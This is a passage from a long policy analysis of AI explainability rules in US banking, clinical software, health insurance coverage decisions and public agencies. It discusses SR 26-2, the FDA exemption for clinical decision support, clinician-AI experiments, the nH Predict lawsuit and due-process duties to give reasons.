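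Materiality is mostly a measure of the danger to the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and a model that wrongly refuses a small group of reliable borrowers may cost the bank very little. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect. A bank could follow the guidelines and still send applicants false reasons for its decisions, which is why the examiners who criticised car lenders' credit notices relied on a different law.

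The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank with many complex models may also need to follow it.

SR 26-2 also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds an unvalidated mortgage model therefore can't object just because the bank departed from the guidance. She has to show that the bank broke a law or acted unsafely or unsoundly.

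That may have become harder since. In August 2026 the agencies issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, which the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) describes as prioritising material financial risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

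The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 2021 handbook on the subject. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the handbook, if a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. Examiners were also supposed to check whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. SR 26-2 has no equivalent instruction.

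Opinions differ on how much the new guidance helps banks. The American Bankers Association welcomed it for leaving room for responsible innovation. An article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the old framework did not suit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, although the agencies had called it guidance. Bankers who remember this may keep following the old practices despite the assurances in SR 26-2.

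### The AI that the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and most older kinds of AI, so it applies to the thousand-input mortgage model. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance therefore does not apply to a language model that reads mortgage applications and recommends decisions. The agencies call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management.

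The gap is awkward because supervisors know these systems are hard to explain. A few weeks after the guidance appeared, the OCC's regular report on banking risks listed "lack of explainability" and difficulties with validation among the problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not appear in the OCC's news releases up to 4 December or in its *2026 Bulletins* (2026). The agencies had already asked banks about AI in 2021, before chatbots became common.

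On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much it may do by itself and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

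Explainability is one of the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks, though, and the agency does not expect them to assess themselves against it. A bank can learn from it what an examiner may ask, but not which answers are good enough.

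Bank examiners have begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That is plausible for testing and record-keeping but less convincing for conceptual soundness, because existing tools rely on someone at the bank being able to describe how the model works.

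### Why complex models struggle with the rules

A bank could try to fill this gap with explanation methods such as Shapley values and LIME. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think these methods are useful but list the same weaknesses seen in credit decisions, such as unfaithful or unstable explanations and no agreed way to test them. They add that an explanation may not hold for a wider population.

Most complaints about these methods concern explanations of single decisions. Supervisors mainly need to understand a model's behaviour as a whole, which is also hard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so a bank could document a model accurately and completely and its supervisor might still not understand it. The paper recommends training supervisors' staff, but training won't raise that limit much.

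Language models are especially difficult to validate. They generate each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs, and a validator may be unable to reproduce a questionable result. Many of their newer uses also have no ready set of correct answers to test against. For example, it is harder for a bank to score a summary of a loan application than to check whether the borrower repaid the loan.

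Some rules for the models that banks use to calculate their capital require results to be "plausible and intuitive". A complex AI model can fail this requirement by producing an estimate that seems odd to experts but turns out to be more accurate than a traditional model's. Without an explanation, the experts can't tell whether an odd estimate is an improvement or a mistake.

The guidelines also set the strictest requirements for the models least able to meet them. A model's risk rating rises with its complexity and the importance of its use, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "somewhat ironic", but it makes sense if the purpose is to discourage banks from using complex models where mistakes are expensive.

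### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose relaxing the demand for explanation in stages. Supervisors would first set different standards for different uses, so a model that decides on loans would have to be more explainable than one that sorts internal emails. A developer who prefers a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones across scenarios with substantially different inputs.

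If a complex model still falls short of the standard, the supervisor could grant a waiver. The model's performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better", and the shortfall in explainability small. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs remain stable, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. If a use could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank might have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as someone finds a relevant flaw.

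Capital calculations need stricter treatment. Capital is money from shareholders and certain other investors that absorbs a bank's losses, and supervisors require more of it when the bank's assets are riskier. Some banks may measure that risk with their own models, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to do so for credit risk. A bank has an obvious interest in a model that makes its loans look safe. The international rules known as Basel III therefore include an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce the result below the one from a standard method:

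risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the models' figure) and (floor × the standard figure)

Suppose the standard method gives a bank 100 billion dollars of risk-weighted assets and its own models give 60 billion. Basel III's floor, once fully phased in, is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank has to use 72.5 billion. With a basic capital requirement of 8%, it needs 5.8 billion dollars of capital instead of 4.8 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a higher floor for complex AI models, or allowing them only for certain kinds of risk. If the supervisor chose 85%, the bank would need 6.8 billion.

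A floor on a bank's capital requirement limits the damage from an overoptimistic model result, even if nobody understands the model. It protects depositors and taxpayers, but it doesn't help a borrower whom the model wrongly rates as risky. She would still need an explanation, or for someone to have tested the model on people like her.

### The case for using only what the bank understands

Some supervisors are stricter. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first considered letting banks use their own credit models in 2001, it warned that a black box that staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence". Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, similarly says that people can't critically assess an AI result if they can't understand, explain or reproduce it.

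The mortgage model shows why this position is attractive. The evidence that its predictions were good came from years when house prices rose, so a waiver based on that evidence would have approved the model just before it failed. Testing it with different inputs might reveal the fault, but only if someone thought to combine small deposits with falling prices, which a validator who understood the model would know to do.

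On the other hand, nobody understands a large model completely, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that explainability is a matter of degree. A strict ban would also stop banks from using models that detect risks better, which could leave the banks less safe. The strength of this argument depends on how soon a bank finds out its model is wrong. A card company usually learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can correct a fraud model quickly. A mortgage may take years to go bad, and a model of losses in a severe recession may have only one or two recessions to learn from. Good past performance is therefore a reasonable substitute for explanation in fraud models, but a poor one in mortgage and recession models.

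Insurance supervisors take a position between the two. In a July 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) says supervisors should require insurers to explain their AI systems' outputs meaningfully, especially when customers or the insurer's solvency could suffer. An insurer could use a complex model only to challenge or fine-tune a traditional one, so that the decision still comes from a model people can follow, or it could deploy the complex model with explanation tools. If the risks are high or those tools are too limited, it should consider a simpler model. But the IAIS doesn't rule out highly complex systems that are still hard to explain, as long as the insurer adds and documents measures such as human oversight.

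Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is more explicit about explanation than the American agencies. Its 2023 principles count a lack of explainability as a source of model complexity, which can raise a model's risk rating. They also require a bank to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. Canada's supervisor went further in a 2023 draft of its guideline E-23, since finalised, which would require validators to ensure that the relevant people can understand the model. Both texts give an examiner firmer grounds than SR 26-2 for asking a bank to explain a model.

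### Models that a bank buys

All of this is harder if the bank bought the model, because its validators may have to assess a design that the supplier keeps secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models.

Countries disagree about what a bank should do in this position. SR 11-7 let the bank rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. Japan's principles acknowledge that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and requires a bank to treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

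Under SR 26-2, the usual principles still apply to bought models. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, although the guidance recognises that the bank may never receive the underlying data or code. The bank can partly make up for this by using its own customers' records to run altered applications through the model, build a simple model for comparison, and check the predictions against later defaults. These tests could expose the deposit problem if the validators suspected it. To learn that the supplier had trained the model only on good years, the validators would need the supplier to disclose the dates of its data.

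The Emirati rule gives banks a strong argument in negotiations, because a supplier that refuses to explain its model can't sell it to any bank that follows the rule. But read literally, the rule could also exclude almost every large language model. Few banks have the money or computing power to build their own, and even a model whose weights are public may come without information about its training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that this may limit banks to using language models for low-risk work. The EU has begun to address the problem with a code of practice for AI developers, which includes a standard form for documenting their models.

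Small banks are the least able to build models or hire people to test them. SR 26-2 generally excludes banks with $30 billion or less in assets. Many small banks depend on core providers, companies that run a bank's basic systems, such as its accounts and payments. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators believe these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their attempts to investigate a product before buying it.

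In September 2026 federal regulators proposed guidance on suppliers of all kinds to replace their 2023 version. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities. The proposal is not binding, and Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 16 December.

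Keeping the bank liable gives it a reason to demand answers, but a small bank that buys from a large supplier may not get any. Supervisors could examine the supplier themselves. One team with access to the code and training data could find a fault that hundreds of banks would otherwise each have to find by testing the model from the outside. The regulators' September plans for closer oversight of core providers are a step in that direction.

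## Explanations for clinicians, patients and people refused medical cover

A hospital doctor may have only a few minutes to assess a computer's recommendation, whereas a bank's validators may have weeks to examine a model before anyone relies on it. The doctor is also often the last person who can stop a wrong recommendation from harming the patient. In the United States, whether the software needs federal review depends partly on whether doctors can check the reasons behind its recommendations.

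### Advice software that is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. A program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
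- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes most AI in radiology, and the third excludes software that advises patients directly. But a program that reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic can qualify, and its maker then doesn't have to show the FDA that it works. Congress in effect let the doctor's review replace the regulator's, which makes sense only if doctors notice when the software is wrong.

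The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance later that month. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the change without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to qualify. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the new position as a significant departure, because software that gives a single recommendation can now avoid regulation. The guidance allows this only when just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

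How soon a predicted event might happen still affects whether the FDA regulates the program. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates someone's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA (2026) treats it as a device, because a doctor in a hurry probably can't review the basis for the prediction. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that alarms for sepsis and stroke remain devices for the same reason.

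Some newer systems work without a clinician's prior review, and a prescribing pilot in Utah may eventually do the same for acne. Federal health officials are considering rules for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### What the doctor can review

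The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Information about how a program was tested helps a doctor decide whether to use it at all. Suppose an antibiotic program recommends a penicillin for a man with pneumonia. It may help his doctor to know that the developers tested the program on 20,000 adults, few of them over 85. But to catch a mistake about this man, she needs to see that the program found no allergy information in his record, so that she can ask him about allergies.

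It is unclear whether a black box can meet the condition. The FDA accepts a summary of the general approach, and gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example of such an approach. On a generous reading, a doctor who knows the training data, the test results and the patient's inputs can review the basis for a black box's recommendation. A stricter reading requires the reasons for that particular recommendation, and a complex model would often fail to meet this requirement. The guidance supports the stricter reading when it adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the patient. But the guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods.

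### Removing the label from health records

Many hospitals get predictive tools through their patient records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

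Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often compared to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

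ONC finalised the removal of both requirements in October 2026, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule meant to reduce burdens on developers. The change takes effect on 28 December. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency originally proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It eventually dropped 14, but still removed the label. Developers will also no longer face federal certification checks on whether they monitor their models for declining performance, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

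ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. That is believable, and a label can't help a doctor catch an error if the doctor never opens it. But Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the actual readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Their job is much like that of a bank's validators. These staff can still demand the same facts in a contract, though a small hospital may have trouble getting them from a large supplier.

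ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA doesn't review software that qualifies for the exemption because clinicians can supposedly review the basis for its recommendations. The label gave clinicians, or their hospital, some of the information they needed for that review. A developer that wants the exemption must still provide a basis for review, but it decides whether it has provided enough, unless the FDA challenges it.

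### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Medical studies provide much better evidence. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

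A good explanation might prevent this by showing doctors when the AI is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

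The participants worked on two cases without help, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. In six other cases they saw an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw X-rays highlighted to explain the predictions. The biased models' highlights often fell on areas unrelated to the disease, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the bias.

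| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model, prediction and explanation | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model, prediction and explanation | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. The participants were not radiologists, and about two-thirds did not know that AI models could be biased in this way. They also answered online, with no real patient at risk. But many hospital doctors are generalists too, and have less time than someone filling in a survey. The experiment tests the assumption behind the exemption, that a clinician who sees the reasons for bad advice will reject it. It doesn't test the exemption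 directly, because the FDA would regulate a model that reads X-rays in any case.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with highlighted images as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the highlighted images added, but the second increase was not significant. The surgeons always worked in this order, so some of the gains may have come from looking at the scans again.

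In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated highlighted images as easy to understand and trustworthy. But trust is a poor measure of success if the purpose is to make people distrust the machine when it is wrong, because an explanation can raise trust in both good and bad advice.

### Advice in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to check than a coloured patch on a scan. If it writes that there is fluid at the base of the left lung, a doctor can look there. In a 2025 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed radiology cases about 12 percentage points more accurately than doctors without AI, and about 7 points more accurately than doctors who saw the model's standard answer. This is some of the best evidence for giving clinicians explanations. But average accuracy can rise because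 doctors accept more good advice, even if they are no better at rejecting bad advice.

Doctors will change their decisions after consulting a language model. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 50 doctors about a patient with chest pain, then let them revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who had seen a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient.

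The same openness is dangerous when the advice is wrong. Also in 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half of them received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. This suggests that training alone does not protect doctors from fluently worded errors, but the trial did not test whether adding reasons would have helped.

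A simple warning might help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments from 2026 in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about the AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. The researchers invented the disease and the samples so nobody could use prior knowledge. Doctors have such knowledge, but they also see so many warnings that they may stop reading them.

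### The case against explaining single decisions

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explaining AI decisions about individual patients was a "false hope", at least with current methods. Their main example is the highlighted X-ray. A bright patch over part of a lung shows which area influenced the model's output, but not what in that area mattered. The model may have responded to fluid, to the edge of the heart, or to a medically irrelevant detail of the image. The doctor has to guess, and she will tend to assume that the model responded to what she would have looked for. An explanation can therefore make her more confident without giving her any new information.

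The explanation method also makes mistakes, as the tests with scrambled models showed. A doctor who doubts a prediction and then looks at its explanation has two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful for developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases, but can't justify a decision about one patient. Doctors and patients should rely on thorough testing, including tests on people from outside the hospital where the developers got their data.

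Doctors already prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work. They prescribed paracetamol for decades, for example, because trials had shown that it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex London has also used this precedent to defend accurate black boxes. Researchers can test AI in trials too, as they have in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

But even when a trial has shown how often a tool is right, a doctor still has to decide whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Suppose a model rates a woman's risk of heart failure as very high, and the explanation lists a potassium reading of 7.9 as the main reason. Her doctor knows that the laboratory has just rejected that blood sample as damaged, so he can ignore the prediction without knowing whether the model is generally accurate or how it weighs potassium against age. The explanation helped because it showed him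 that the prediction relied on a bad reading, even though it could never have proved the prediction right.

This reply works for models that use a moderate number of meaningful facts, which are also the models that can qualify for the FDA's exemption. It is much weaker for X-rays and other images. Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument there, because a doctor cannot check a pixel against the patient's notes.

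### What the patient hears

American doctors need a patient's informed consent to treatment, so they must describe the treatment, its important risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Roughly half the states require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and most of the others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Doctors have never had to list the textbooks and colleagues they consulted, and courts have not generally treated software differently. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that a program suggested, she should tell the patient about the drug's side effects, but she usually need not explain or even mention the program.

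That could change in states that use the patient's point of view. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, collected 2,675 responses to invented cases in which people chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic. Respondents divided almost evenly, and more chose AI when their own doctor explained that it had proved more accurate. If half of all patients would choose a human doctor instead, a reasonable patient would probably want to know about the AI's role. The argument is weaker when a human doctor makes the final decision, because the survey did not offer that choice.

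Some legislatures have acted before the courts. Texas now requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Neither law requires providers to explain how AI affected a patient's care, so patients who want to know still have to ask their doctor, who may be unable to answer.

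### When the doctor and the machine disagree

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is broadly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. A doctor who gives a dangerous dose can't defend herself just by saying the software recommended it. If she ignores the software and follows accepted practice, she will usually avoid liability, even if the software was right.

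The court therefore mostly needs the doctor's reasons, rather than an explanation of the software's output. A note in the record such as "ignored high-risk alert, potassium sample damaged" would help her a great deal. If she followed the alert without understanding it, she has little to write down and may have to answer for a mistake that only the developer could have explained.

Jurors may also punish doctors for using the independent judgment that the FDA's exemption assumes. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, American adults acted as jurors in an invented case against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. The share siding with the patient was 50.0% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's findings even when she thinks they are wrong.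 The jurors, however, knew the AI had been right, which a radiologist would not know at the time.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

A doctor who uses AI generally wants her patient to recover, but an insurer that uses AI to review care also has to pay for that care. The best-known American dispute is about nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital.

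Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He was in Medicare Advantage, the part of the federal health programme for older people that private insurers run. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

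The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, knowing that the tool was often wrong. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only helps with planning care, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. No court had decided between these accounts when Potter reviewed the case in late September 2026.

The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate also comes from the suit. According to the complaint, patients who appealed got about 90% of denials overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% upwards. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make 90% too high for denials in general. But many patients who don't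 appeal are old, ill or unaware that they can, so the denials they accept are not necessarily correct.

Internal Navihealth documents obtained by the news outlet STAT set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, that margin is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee who allowed one person a longer stay would have to offset it with a shorter one for someone else. A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the families' account, but it doesn't show that the tool was the cause.

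In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The plan's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so UnitedHealth may have broken its contract if an algorithm made them instead. Potter reports that the company has since had to hand over internal information. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

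### A medical reason that hides the tool

Suppose an 84-year-old woman breaks her hip, and a tool predicts that she will need 17 days in a nursing home. On day 17 her insurer writes that she can walk 15 metres with a frame, no longer needs daily skilled therapy, and could continue recovering at home. All of this may be true, but she could have walked the same distance on day 13, when the insurer said nothing. If the tool had predicted 25 days, the insurer might have sent the letter eight days later with the same medical facts.

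The letter gives reasons for ending her care but doesn't explain why the insurer ended it on that day. Those reasons could satisfy a rule that requires specific medical reasons. The letter would still be unfaithful if the insurer had taken the date from the prediction and an employee had then looked for facts to support it. A loan notice written that way, as some of Earnest's allegedly were, breaks federal lending rules. An insurer's medical reason is harder to challenge, because it may be medically sound even if nobody used it to make the decision.

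Neither the woman nor her doctor can detect this from her letter. Someone with the insurer's records could compare the date each patient's cover ended with the date the tool predicted. If the dates nearly always matched, while patients' recoveries varied widely, the medical reasons given would probably not be the real ones. An investigator could also check whether a reviewer had opened the patient's notes before signing the denial, and for how long. The complaint in a separate suit against Cigna alleges that the insurer's doctors rejected claims in batches, at about one a second.

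An appeal doesn't usually uncover any of this, because the reviewer looks at whether the woman needs more care, not at how the insurer decided that she didn't. This helps her because she can win without proving anything about an algorithm, but her success won't change the letter the next patient gets. Potter reports that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so over 300,000 denials were reversed and about 2.8 million were never challenged.

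### Rules that require a decision about the patient

Since 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. An insurer may use software to predict how long she will need care, but CMS guidance from February 2024 forbids it to end her care based on that prediction alone. It must first assess her actual condition. A doctor or another suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds.

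These rules came too late to help Gene Lokken, and they would still allow the invented letter. The insurer did assess the woman's condition, and it can say the prediction was only one consideration. Unless CMS examines the insurer's records, the rule against relying on a prediction "alone" is almost impossible to enforce.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and her doctor's recommendation. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of people, which would rule out a prediction based only on similar patients. State regulators may inspect the software. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also passed laws that limit AI in coverage decisions.

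SB 1120 makes insurers describe their use of AI in their written policies, but it does not require them to say in a denial letter that software contributed to the decision. The law also does little for people in Lokken's position, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. State insurance law also largely does not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

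Human reviewers can make a large difference if their review is genuine. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatment in six states, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from those records for Texas, where the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. The suppliers receive part of the savings from denials, so they have little reason to want such a high approval rate.

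These reviewers seem to have been swayed much less by the AI than the clinicians in the experiments, though the records don't show how many of their decisions were correct. Their task was also different, since they reviewed requests because the AI had not approved them, and Medicare had counted how often they disagreed with it. The same records show that CMS had sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers for faults such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. CMS had not made these demands public, and patients would not have learned of them from the letters they received.

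## Reasons in courts and public agencies

Lazar's argument that the powerful must be able to explain how they decide is strongest for courts and public agencies, because people can't take their cases elsewhere. A refused borrower can try another bank, and a patient who distrusts her insurer may be able to change insurers next year, but a defendant can't choose a rival court, and someone who depends on disability benefits has only one government to ask for them. Public bodies can also lock people up, which no lender or insurer may do.

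The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from taking away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. "Property" includes a teacher's job during her contract and a benefit that someone already qualifies for. Due process normally requires the state to tell people why it intends to act and give them a fair chance to answer. Courts value this partly because it treats people fairly and partly because it prevents mistakes, which the affected person is often best placed to notice. Private companies have no such constitutional duty, so a borrower who is refused a loan has to rely on a particular statute, and a patient on her insurance contract.

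### Reasons given at the time

Federal agencies must also stand by the reasons they gave when they acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders because it believed earlier court rulings forbade this. The Supreme Court disagreed with the SEC's reading of those rulings and sent the case back. The SEC might have found other facts to justify the same order, but it had not done so, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had used.

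An agency's lawyers can't justify its decision with a better argument that they thought of after someone sued. Courts and legislatures have more freedom. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* explains that an appeal court may uphold a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons, and that judges regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to cut a disabled man's home care from 30 hours a week to 20, and tells him only that his assessment score has changed. After he sues, the agency hires a statistician, who calculates Shapley values and reports that the main factor was the man's new ability to dress himself. In 2020, when the Supreme Court stopped the government from ending a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, it held that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones.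 It is not obvious whether the statistician's report elaborates on the agency's original reason or adds a new one.

If the agency kept the model and the man's data, the calculation arguably counts as elaboration, because it shows what produced the score at the time. But the official who signed the notice didn't know about the dressing, so she can't have relied on it. The statistician also had to choose a comparison group, and another group might have produced a different main factor. An agency that makes this choice during a lawsuit can pick whichever reason is easiest to defend, which *Chenery* forbids its lawyers to do. It would be much safer to calculate the explanation before the decision, have the official read it, and store it in the man's file.

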